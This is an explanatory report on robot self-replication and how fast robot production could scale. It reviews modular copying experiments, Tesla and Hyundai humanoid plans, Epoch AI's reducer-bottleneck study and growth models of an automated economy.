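Spare modules lay scattered around the parent robot. An operator steered the parent with three commands (step forward, turn left and turn right) until it touched a module and magnets joined the two. Once the parent had collected as many modules as it was made of, the new modules folded into a three-dimensional body. A scripted movement then pulled the two robots apart, and the operator made the new one turn several times to show that it worked.

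To count as a copy, the new robot must have the same number of modules as its parent, connected in the same pattern. The team also checked where each module ended up, using an index:

σ = (original modules in the parent + collected modules in the copy) / 2n

Here n is the number of modules in one robot. Both demonstrations scored σ = 1, which means the parent kept all its own modules and the copy consisted entirely of new ones. But σ would also be 1 if a person had assembled the copy by hand, so it doesn't measure how much of the assembly the robot did.

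The process worked once for each body shape. The paper gives no times or success rate, and the team has not yet tested whether a copy can make another copy. The 2003 robot achieved more in these respects. It and the Cornell cubes could also work without anyone steering them because their parts were always in the same places. The Columbia modules were scattered, so a person had to guide the robot to them.

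Replacing that person would require a controller that can find loose parts and cope with a body whose shape keeps changing. Wyder and colleagues plan to use machine learning for this, but their simulator was too slow to train such a controller.

### Living with damage and repairing it

Learned controllers can already help a robot keep moving after damage. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes robots made of legs that can each work alone. The researchers trained a single controller to handle missing parts, including kinds of damage that were not in its training, but the robot stays damaged until someone fits a new leg. The bricks in *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025) can together recognise the shape they form, but they would need some means of moving before they could repair it themselves.

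Replacing parts would be more practical if they were easier to connect. *Designing and Validating a Self-Aligning Tool Changer for Modular Reconfigurable Manipulation Robots* (2026) presents a coupling meant to let a walking robot change its own tools, such as a gripper, at a rotating rack it carries. Slanted walls and triangular guides bring the two halves into line, so the robot needn't position them exactly. A similar coupling might let a robot replace a worn joint, if its designers had made the joint removable.

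Most equipment isn't designed to come apart so easily. *A Modular Dual-Arm Robotic Cell for Disassembly and Repair* (2026) describes two robot arms that take apart and repair industrial control electronics. One arm can steady the housing while the other removes the screws, and force sensors in the wrists help the arms avoid cracking old plastic or bending a circuit board. The software combines reusable operations instead of following a separate procedure for each device. The devices are not robots, but robot controllers contain similar electronics. This work is therefore closer to the repairs that technicians now do in factories than the work with magnetic modules is.

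### From assembly to manufacture

In all the copying experiments, people had made the modules beforehand. To make a Truss Link, for example, people buy the motors, controller and batteries, and print the connector shells and magnet holders in plastic. They add magnets, springs, screws and threaded inserts, glue the connectors to the motor shafts, and smooth and grease the surfaces that rub. A robot joins the links only after people have done all this work. Joining ready-made modules is a simple form of level 2, in which robots assemble robots.

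Simpler starting parts make copying harder, partly because there are more of them to join. Suppose each join succeeds 99% of the time. A robot made of six subsystems needs at least five joins, and about 95% of copies will have no failures. If each subsystem arrives as 50 separate parts, the robot needs at least 299 joins, and only about 5% of copies will have no failures. To get back to 95%, the robot would have to fail only about once in 5,800 joins, or detect and correct its failures, as Yaskawa's arms do when they retry a screw. The joins also become more varied. Magnets can pull two modules into line, but they can't wind a coil or press a bearing onto a shaft. The robot needs tools for those jobs, and a full copy would need them too.

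Some systems start from simpler material. In *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues present a set of basic building blocks from which robots can make more robots, including larger ones. The machine in *1D Printing of Recyclable Robots* (2017) designs a robot for a required behaviour and folds it automatically from a strip, but somebody has to manufacture the strip first. 3D printing had not removed the need for manufactured parts when *More Recent Developments* appeared, because printers still could not make a complete robot unaided, with all the materials needed for its electronics, motors and power source.

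Robots built from Truss Links would take a modest step to level 3, where robots make the components, if they ran the printer, finished the connector shells and fitted them to a working link. Chips, magnets and batteries could still come from outside. The new link would then have to become part of a robot that makes the next link.

FANUC's robots already make components on a much larger scale, with people doing the remaining jobs. A laboratory experiment could add a precise account of those jobs if researchers reported the hours of human work per copy, the failures over many trials and whether the third generation works as well as the first. Making a motor from wire, magnets and steel would be a much stronger result than printing a shell, because the modular robots at Cornell and Columbia all run on motors they cannot make.

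## Forecasts of robot production and how they have fared

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the world made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The carmaker Tesla is installing a production line designed to make a million a year. Some forecasts start from company plans, others from the number of jobs robots might do, and others from the supply of factories and parts. Forecasts also differ in whether they count capacity (the most a line could make), output (what it does make) or stock (the number of robots in use, which builds up over several years).

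### Tesla's promises and results

Tesla plans to make its Optimus humanoid at two sites. *特斯拉人形机器人产线双线推进，马斯克称“量产爬坡史上最难* (胡, 2026) gives the planned capacity as 1 million a year at Fremont, California, and in the long run 10 million a year in Texas, where production should start around the summer of 2027. Tesla listed both plants as under construction in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), but gave no capacity for either and warned that installed capacity is not the same as the current production rate.

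In October 2026 Tesla announced that early production of its Optimus humanoid robot had begun at Fremont. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that most of the line was in place but reaching its full rate would take "a year, maybe longer", according to Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*. The full rate is about 20,000 robots a week. Tesla's report for the quarter gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue, and Musk advised against expecting large sales in 2027, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December he predicted that Tesla would be making a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

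Tesla's earlier promises help readers judge these dates. Several appear in Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) and techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*. Musk made another at Davos, reported in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* (2026). 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026) covers the delay to Optimus V3, the newest design.

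| Promise | Made | Reported by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 robots in 2025 | 2025 or earlier | techyes | Tesla probably missed it |
| Unveil Optimus V3 in February or March 2026 | October 2025 | Tesla North | No unveiling yet, and no firm date |
| A line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026 | October 2025 | Tesla North | Most of the line is in place, but the full rate is at least a year away |
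| Start the first production line before the end of 2026 | Early 2026 | techyes | Tesla kept this date |
| Sales to the public by the end of 2027 | January 2026 | Quiroz-Gutierrez | Still open, though Tesla now expects its first customers to be companies |

Tesla has clearly kept only one of its dates, the one for "early production", which was the easiest to keep because the term sets no minimum quantity. The dates it missed depended on a finished design or on volume. 胡 also cites media reports that Tesla asked suppliers to be ready for 1,000 robots a week by September 2026 and 2,000 to 2,500 a week by the end of the year. Tesla hasn't published the output figures needed to check whether it reached those rates. At 2,500 a week, output would be an eighth of the full Fremont rate.

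Musk explains the slow start by saying that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and the slowest of them sets the pace. According to AllMind's transcript of a July call, he told investors that the robot had no existing supply chain, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. He also said the first stage of the ramp would be "quite flat and long". *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the design is also unfinished, with the hands, some custom gears, durability and AI still needing work. Musk wants to be sure that an Optimus doesn't wear out after a month.

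Musk has strong reasons to forecast high production. He expects Optimus to eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, although it brings in none today. BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026) describes him as betting Tesla's future growth on humanoids rather than cars. His admissions about hands and durability go against his own interest, so they deserve more weight than his production targets.

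Tesla plans to use the first Optimus robots from its Fremont line to produce training data rather than to build more robots. *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 10,000 to 20,000 of them, roughly as many humanoids as the whole world made in 2025, will practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". Musk has said that Optimus already does some tasks autonomously in Tesla's factories, and he plans to start with simple factory skills. But he also told investors in July 2026 that no humanoid could yet do "generalized tasks", and assembling an Optimus, which has 10,000 parts, would presumably involve many different tasks.

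Musk also says that Tesla itself makes nearly all the manufacturing equipment for Optimus, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). This gives Tesla higher closure than a firm that buys its machines, but people may still do most of the work.

### Hyundai's smaller plan

Hyundai, the South Korean carmaker that owns Boston Dynamics, plans to make 30,000 of the robotics firm's Atlas humanoids a year by 2028 at its site near Savannah, Georgia, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028*. That would be 3% of Tesla's target for Fremont, but nearly twice the world's humanoid output in 2025.

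Hyundai plans to start the robots in 2028 on jobs such as parts sequencing, which means putting parts in the order the assembly line needs them. It expects them to be able to assemble components by 2030, though they will be building cars rather than other robots. Like Tesla, Hyundai has a commercial interest in sounding ambitious, but it can use Atlas in its own factories, so it depends less on finding outside customers. Nobody can check whether Hyundai has met the target before 2028.

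### Projections that start from demand

The investment bank Morgan Stanley has projected a billion humanoids by 2050. If this means robots in use, and each one lasts ten years, factories would have to make 100 million a year to replace the old ones. To reach that level, annual output would have to double between 12 and 13 times from 16,000 in 2025, or about once every two years. Humanoid output has recently grown much faster than that, but growth would have to continue for 25 years. The projection also depends on robots being able to do a large share of the world's manual work at a price employers will pay. A bank gains from excitement about a new industry because it earns fees from investors and from companies that raise money. Nobody will be able to check the projection for more than two decades.

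In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the writer Benjamin Todd suggests, more boldly, that a billion robots a year might be possible within five years, once robots can truly replace human workers. He starts from a price of $100,000 at an output of 10,000 a year, and assumes that costs fall by 20% with every doubling of output, as they have for solar panels. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would cut the price to around $10,000 (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A robot at that price, working day and night for three years, costs about 40 cents an hour before maintenance and electricity. Todd expects the full cost to be below a dollar an hour, and demand to reach about a billion robots a year.

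Todd bases his estimate of potential supply on the car industry, which switched to making planes and tanks during the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kg each. If factories could turn half that mass into 80 kg robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds up to a billion. He notes that without the car factories, it would take 17 years to get from 10,000 to a billion even if output doubled every year.

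A car plant has plenty of steel and floor space but few of the machines that make a robot's precision parts. One of Todd's readers replied that the supply of parts, rather than the factory, usually limits production, and guessed that robots would take 20 years to go from laboratory to mass production. Todd acknowledges that a particular component might prove to be the bottleneck.

### Epoch AI's estimate from factories and parts

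Denain and Rivière tried to find that component. Epoch AI doesn't make robots, and the study doesn't predict when they will become capable of most manual work. It asks how fast production could grow if they did, with almost unlimited money and with ordinary human engineers and workers in charge. It starts with output in 2025 and recent growth:

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
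|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |

Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend because it starts from a tiny base and because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They trust the quadruped trend more, since those robots already do inspection and security work. If all the trends continued to 2031, the world would have about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. (These totals fit the doubling times only if they count every robot made up to then, rather than one year's output.)

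Early figures for 2026 don't suggest a slowdown in humanoid sales. UBTECH's sales in the first half of the year roughly matched Epoch's estimate for all makers in all of 2025, though Epoch may have counted the company's smaller models differently.

To estimate the effect of a sudden rise in demand, the study compares yearly growth in production before and after six historical shocks. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War shock and 2.8-fold a year after it, so the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 2.2. The multiplier for Soviet tanks rose from 1.32 to 1.91, a factor of 1.4. Denain and Rivière use these two factors as the ends of their range. American tanks fall within it, as do American and European artillery shells since the war in Ukraine. American synthetic rubber is far above it, having gone from no growth to 4.65-fold growth, and small first-person-view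 drones are below it, at 1.11 to 1.32.

Quadruped output now grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that rate by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2-fold to 5-fold growth, or a doubling every five to eight months. Output of arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months. These comparisons may overstate how fast robot production could grow, because wartime governments could order whole industries to change products. But they could also understate it, because robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour might attract far more money than any of the six products did.

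According to the study, building a new factory in China takes at least six to nine months. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months. In Western countries, building a factory usually takes two years or more, although converting an existing American car plant can take as little as six to ten months.

Fremont is an early test of that last figure. Tesla planned to stop making two car models there in the second quarter of 2026, and it had started producing robots by 21 October, so the conversion took less than seven months if the cars stopped on schedule. This fits the study's estimate well. But Musk expects the line to take at least another year to reach full speed. A factory's opening date may therefore be a poor guide to when it will produce in volume, particularly when the product is new.

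### Reducers as the bottleneck

To find out which parts would run out first, Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number that one robot needs. Most parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and tens of billions of bearings, which NASA's group had listed as likely vitamin parts for its Moon factory. Reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints, are much scarcer. The study distinguishes three types:

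- Planetary reducers, for joints that carry heavy loads: 3 million a year ÷ 6 per humanoid = 500,000 humanoids
- Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows: 2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids
- Strain wave reducers, for tight spaces such as wrists: 12 million ÷ 12 = 1,000,000 humanoids

The world's reducer makers could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the output in 2025, and only if they supplied no other customers. Making more planetary reducers wouldn't help unless the output of cycloidal reducers also rose. Strain wave reducers would also run short above one million humanoids a year, torque sensors and high-resolution encoders above 1.25 million, and planetary roller screws above 1.5 million. Denain and Rivière think their figures for these other parts are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little data.

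Estimates of strain wave reducer supply differ widely. 克雷西 (2026), in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！*, reports that a million Optimus robots would need 14 million strain wave reducers, six times the world's current output. That implies the world makes about 2.3 million a year, whereas Epoch estimates 12 million. At 14 per robot, the lower figure would be enough for about 167,000 Optimus robots and the higher for about 857,000. On either figure, Tesla's Fremont line at full capacity would need more strain wave reducers than the world now makes. Asked about gear supply at the shareholder meeting, Musk said Tesla was inventing new ways to make gears, but he named no suppliers. Hyundai's target looks much easier to supply. If Atlas needs as many planetary reducers as Epoch's typical humanoid, 30,000 robots would take 180,000, or 6% of world output.

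Reducer makers can expand more easily than chip makers, because their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres and they don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on existing plans, and think a demand shock could raise it 10 to 30 times. The number of reducers per robot could also rise, since a humanoid with very dexterous hands might need three times as many as the fairly simple robot in the study. The reducers for its fingers would have to be much smaller than the usual kinds.

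Musk expects another shortage, in AI chips. He says existing suppliers can't make enough of them for Optimus at scale, and Tesla plans its own chip factory, with volume production in late 2028. Denain and Rivière don't include AI chips among the humanoid parts they single out as scarce.

Denain and Rivière then combine the limits on factories and parts to estimate how many robots the world could be making per year by the end of 2030, assuming the demand shock comes at the end of 2027. Much of 2028 would go into building capacity, leaving about two years of real growth for humanoids. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably simple hands. Extrapolating from historical growth rates alone had given 10 to 30 million. Tesla plans a combined capacity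 of 11 million a year at its two plants, which is more than the study's plausible range for the whole world, but it hasn't promised to reach that by 2030.

The number of other robots could grow faster because they need fewer scarce parts. The study's central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million a year. Its estimates for drones are 100 to 200 million achievable and 300 to 500 million physically possible, partly because small workshops can make drones before anyone builds large factories, as Ukraine has shown.

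Epoch released a set of robotics questions with the forecasting platform Metaculus alongside the study. Such questions have a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer. Tesla's target of 10 million robots a year in Texas has no completion date, so no one can yet say whether Tesla has missed it.

### Rodney Brooks on touch and dexterity

All these large numbers depend on robots becoming useful enough for people to want millions of them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, thinks this is decades away for humanoids. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he calls the idea that they will soon match people at manual work "pure fantasy thinking". He also has a commercial interest, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he bothers if humanoids are about to take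 over.

Brooks's main argument is that companies lack the right data to teach robots dexterity. They hope a neural network will learn it from huge numbers of examples, as other networks learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text. In each of those cases, Brooks says, engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering that kept what a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Tesla and Figure were training their humanoids largely on video of people at work, which shows how their hands move but doesn't record their sense of touch.

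People rely heavily on touch to handle objects. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long, although she could still see her hands and feel her muscles.

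Brooks also doubts the hardware. He writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, and that the standard robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, much as in the 1960s. By his rule of thumb, the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

Brooks's readers raised several objections. One pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity is far from what factory work requires. Another suggested that robots could use other signals in place of touch, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks didn't dispute this, but said he was criticizing training with ordinary cameras alone. A third noted that sceptics had once said language models could never master language without senses, and had been wrong.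 This is probably the best objection, though the same reader conceded that there is no supply of data for learning dexterity comparable to the internet's text.

Denain and Rivière argue that the first large markets may not need dexterous hands. Warehouses and light manufacturing can use simple grippers, and the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with them. This weakens Brooks's case as an argument against robots in general. It weakens it less as an argument against humanoids, because their makers justify the human shape by saying that the robot can take over any manual job without changes to the workplace.

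The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Brooks on hardware. A year after his essay, Musk named the hand as the main design problem for Optimus, because its fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough to survive constant wear. Tesla's training plans have also moved beyond video, and its robots will first watch people and then practise for themselves. This could in principle let them learn from forces as well as images. Yaskawa's screw-driving arms do reliable assembly work without human-like hands. Brooks's ten-year estimate will take much longer to test.

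Brooks also objects to the way today's humanoids walk. They balance by putting a lot of energy into stiff, heavy legs, and that energy can injure a bystander if the robot falls. A robot twice as tall weighs about eight times as much and falls from twice the height, so a simple topple releases about 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size humanoid while it walks, and expects regulators to keep such robots apart from people until someone finds a safer design. A commenter who evidently works for the humanoid maker Agility Robotics replied that fenced-off work areas are normal in robotics, and that a robot safe enough to leave them was about 24 months away.

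### When robots would speed up their own production

Denain and Rivière mostly leave robots that build robots out of their estimates. They expect the effect to become important only after the first few waves of production, when many capable robots are already at work. Robots could then build factories faster, help make components and produce training data. The training data will probably come first, because even a clumsy robot can produce it by practising, as Tesla intends its robots to do at its academy. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI, with robots building factories around the clock, could make the whole expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history, but he doesn't derive the figure.

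Replacing assembly workers might help less than it seems, because factories would need few of them relative to the number of robots made. The study estimates that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff, or one person for every 83 to 250 robots. That may be too low, since Agility plans 500 staff for a 70,000-square-foot plant. The same density across the study's 110 million square feet would mean about 786,000 people, although larger plants should need fewer per robot. If one humanoid working long hours at a slow pace does as much as one person on a single shift, replacing all 786,000 would take less than 8% of one year's output.

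But those robots would still need reducers to put into the joints. To raise the limit on output, robots would have to help make the reducers, and eventually the machine tools that cut them. FANUC's robots already tend machine tools without human-like hands, so Brooks's objection applies less to making components than to final assembly.

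## How fast robots could multiply if they made everything they need

If robots could make reducers, machine tools and everything else that goes into a robot, each new robot could help make the next, and their number would grow like savings at compound interest. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this process an industrial explosion, meaning accelerating growth driven by robots and factories that produce more robots and factories. Nobody has observed one, so estimates of its speed come from models and depend heavily on the assumptions.

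### Forethought's two estimates

Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, that this AI labour is cheap and plentiful, and that physical technology stays as it is today. They call their work a rough research note.

They expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching each one through a phone camera and giving advice. More productive workers (2×), better-run firms (3×) and more people in manual jobs (2×) might together raise physical output about tenfold, but only once. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and a large set of factories can then build a copy of itself, though no single robot can. In the third, very small machines do the building, because small objects are quicker to make.

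Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time at the start of the second stage in two ways. The first compares the value that factories add in a year with the value of the factories themselves. The note gives these figures for US manufacturing in 2022 as $2.6bn and $5.4bn. Both must be in trillions, since private US firms own about $27 trillion of equipment and buildings, according to Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The slip doesn't change the ratio. The note also prints the formula upside down, as output divided by capital, which would give about six months. The right way up, it gives:

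5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

That is how long the factories take to produce their own value. If new factories immediately helped to build others, growth would compound and the doubling time would be about 1.4 years (2.1 × ln 2). Davidson and Hadshar use the simpler figure of two years, then divide it by 2 to 4 because they expect AI to run factories much better than people do. Their result of a year or less depends on that divisor, which is a guess.

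The second estimate is of how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would do six times as much, because it works day and night (3×) and is more productive than the average worker (2×). Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. (The printed formula is again upside down, and would give 2.4 years.) They lengthen this to between one and two years because new factories cost more than rented space and fast construction costs extra, then shorten it to about a year or less because AI would replace the designers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

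Davidson and Hadshar are right to give this second method less weight. UBTECH reported that its Walker S2 works at 30 to 50% of human pace. At that pace, a robot working day and night would do the work of 0.9 to 1.5 people and take 1.7 to 2.8 years to earn back $100,000, before any of the adjustments. The method also values a robot's work at today's wages, which would probably fall if robots became common.

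The estimated doubling time is about a year in the note's main text, but "a few years" at the end of its appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Growth could also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on the history of other industries, that the number of robots will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, each doubling would be about 21% shorter than the last, and the number of robots would become infinite in just under five years. Shortages of energy or materials would stop this long before then, so the calculation mainly shows why the curve shouldn't be extended too far. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the fastest doubling time would be days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies and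 rats.

### Von Neumann's growth rate in a toy economy

Comparing a factory's output with the factory's value leaves out the mines and power stations that supply it. Binder, a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, includes them. He assumes that robots and AI can do every job in production, that production methods stay as they were in 2017, and that there is no foreign trade. At first he also assumes that people consume nothing and all output goes into growth.

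John von Neumann, who described the self-copying machine, also worked out the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. An invented economy with two sectors shows the idea:

- In the steelworks, each machine makes 20 tons of steel a year.
- In the machine shop, each machine builds two new machines a year, using 10 tons of steel for each.
- A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

In this example, the economy starts with 100 machines, 50 in the steelworks and 50 in the shop. The steelworks makes 1,000 tons a year, enough for 100 new machines, and the shop can build exactly 100. Ten machines wear out each year, so the stock grows by 90, a rate of 0.9 a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, the stock doubles in ln 2 / 0.9 = 0.77 years, or about nine months.

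No other split gives faster steady growth. With 80 machines in the shop and 20 in the steelworks, there is only enough steel for 40 new machines, and three-quarters of the shop is idle. To reach that rate, the economy would first have to move machines into steelmaking or build more machines for it.

The same calculation for many sectors needs one equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each sector's annual output, and g is the growth rate. For each unit of a sector's output, A gives the goods used up, D the goods needed to replace worn-out equipment, and B the stock of equipment and buildings required. In the toy economy, s tons of steel and m machines a year must satisfy s = 10m and m = (0.1 + g)(s/20 + m/2), which gives g = 0.9 again. For a real economy, a computer finds the largest feasible g and the mix of industries that achieves it.

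### Binder's results

The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses tables with 398 sectors and adds two more, for robots and for the data centres that run their AI. In its model, a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it works almost all the time. In the central case, factories run day and night, as in a wartime emergency, and stop only for needs such as maintenance. The economy then grows at a continuous rate of 0.788 a year, so it doubles in ln 2 / 0.788 = 0.88 years, or about 10.6 months.

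The next table adds one cost at a time, so each row includes those above it.

| Cost included | Growth rate, today's hours | Doubling time | Growth rate, emergency hours | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 14 months | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 15 months | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels at twice the cost | 0.51 | 16 months | 0.70 | 12 months |
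| Building delays | 0.45 | 18 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 36 months | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robot costs matter more than Binder (2026) sometimes suggests in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times the computing, growth in the central case would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and doubling would take 18 months. Yet Binder writes that a tenfold rise in these costs would not affect growth significantly. Present hardware costs are close to this pessimistic case. A $100,000 robot working at 40% of human pace costs as much per unit of work as a full-pace robot priced at $250,000, about eight times Binder's figure.

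**Depletion** of oil and gas would slow growth much more than depletion of metals. If mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took five times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall only from 0.788 to 0.780. If extracting oil and gas took five times as much, it would fall to 0.582. The construction needed to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil.

**Building delays** slow growth more when an economy is growing faster, because unfinished factories tie up machines that could be building others. In the toy economy, a six-month wait before each new machine starts work would cut the growth rate from 0.9 to 0.63. In his table, Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. He counts the delay as half the construction time, since builders use the materials gradually, so a six-month delay means a year of construction.

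Electrification would also slow growth. Even at the lower costs projected for 2030, an economy would grow at 0.45 a year on solar power with four hours of battery storage, and at 0.50 on nuclear power. Four hours of storage would not last a night, so the solar figure is probably too high for an economy that ran on solar power alone.

Consumption has the largest effect in the table. If people consumed half of output, the economy would double about every 20 months, but the goods and services they received would also double in that time.

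As a check, Binder made a similar calculation for 18 rich countries, assuming free labour and today's working hours. Apart from Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data look unreliable, the countries have growth rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, so the result isn't peculiar to American industry.

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such growth, like the toy economy with too few machines in its steelworks. To reach the fastest-growing mix, machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of US output to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Robot manufacturing would need only 1.4%. Binder therefore expects a transition of several years after full automation becomes possible. In his model, where a planner directs investment, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. The number of robots grows from almost nothing to tens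 of millions within a few years, which Binder considers broadly comparable with Epoch AI's estimates for 2030.

### The production-feedback number

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) treats humanoids as a population with births and deaths. It assumes one worldwide population of average robots, with rates that stay constant over each period. It doesn't model energy, chips or materials separately.

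Their central result comes from comparing how many robots the existing stock adds with how many it loses:

- *a* is the number of working humanoids, in billions.
- *r* is the number of new robots that each robot contributes per year while robots are still few. It covers work anywhere in the production chain, from mining to assembly.
- *K* is the feedback, or how each robot's contribution changes as the stock grows. The contribution at stock *a* is *r* exp(*Ka*). *K* is positive if a larger stock makes each robot more productive, and negative if robots get in each other's way, for example by competing for scarce parts.
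- *d* is the share of robots retired each year. If robots last five years on average, *d* = 1/5 = 0.2.

The stock gains *a* × *r* exp(*Ka*) robots a year and loses *a* × *d*. Dividing the gain by the loss gives the production-feedback number:

P = (r / d) exp(Ka)

If P is above 1, the stock grows by itself, and if P is below 1, it shrinks unless people keep making robots. The yearly growth rate is *d* × (P − 1). P is like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the number of people each patient infects before recovering.

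If there is no feedback (K = 0), robots last five years and each robot adds 0.25 new robots a year, then P = 0.25 / 0.2 = 1.25. Each robot adds 1.25 new ones over its life, and the stock grows by 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, or 5% a year, which doubles it in about 14 years. If the robots lasted ten years, P would be 2.5, growth would be 15% a year, and the stock would double in under five years. Better maintenance can therefore raise growth as much as faster production can.

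The feedback can limit how large the robot stock grows, or set a size the stock must pass before it can grow by itself. With K = −0.1 and robots that again last five years, growth stops at about 2.2 billion robots, when P has fallen to 1. With K = +0.1 and only 0.15 new robots per robot per year, P starts at 0.75 and the stock shrinks. But if people built more than about 2.9 billion robots, P would pass 1 and the stock would start to grow by itself.

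The paper's baseline leaves out robots that make robots. It starts from about 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and reaches Morgan Stanley's projection of a billion in 2050. If the same curve continued, there would be 3.96 billion humanoids and 10.19 billion people in 2100, so people would still outnumber humanoids. Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge that the curve's close fit to the points between 2025 and 2050 is weak evidence about the future, because those points also come from a Morgan Stanley forecast.

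Zaccone and colleagues then calculate how much robot-made robots would have to add. Without feedback, an extra 3% a year from 2050 would be enough for humanoids to match people in number by 2100. If robots last ten years, each would have to make 0.13 new robots a year, or P = 1.3. In the most extreme case, humanoids match people in number by 2050. Robots begin contributing in 2035, with positive feedback (K = 0.10) and a net contribution that starts at 20.5% a year, on top of everything that people make. To get there at a constant rate, the stock would have to grow by 73.5% a year for 25 years. Zaccone and colleagues chose these figures to produce that result, not as a forecast.

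P will be hard to measure. By the rough estimate given earlier, FANUC's factories make about 35 new robots a year for each robot at work in them. Using 35 as *r* would give an enormous P, but people and suppliers do much of the work of making those robots. A fair measure would count only the robots' share of all the labour that goes into a new robot, including the labour of making its steel and chips. It would also divide by the number of all robots in use, including those that do other work, such as greeting customers.

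Binder's growth rate implies a much higher P than the 5% example. If robots last five years and their number grows at a rate of 0.788 a year, each must contribute 0.988 new robots a year, so P is about 4.9. The economy in Binder's model puts nearly everything into growth, whereas most humanoids in the other model could be doing housework.

### What follows from the arithmetic

If machines can do all the work of making machines, growth compounds, and present-day methods are productive enough to make it fast. By Binder's estimate, the doubling time would stay within two years despite a tenfold error in robot costs, much more expensive mining or a switch to solar power, taken one at a time. Heavy consumption combined with today's working hours would raise it to about three years, which is still much faster than current economies, which double over decades.

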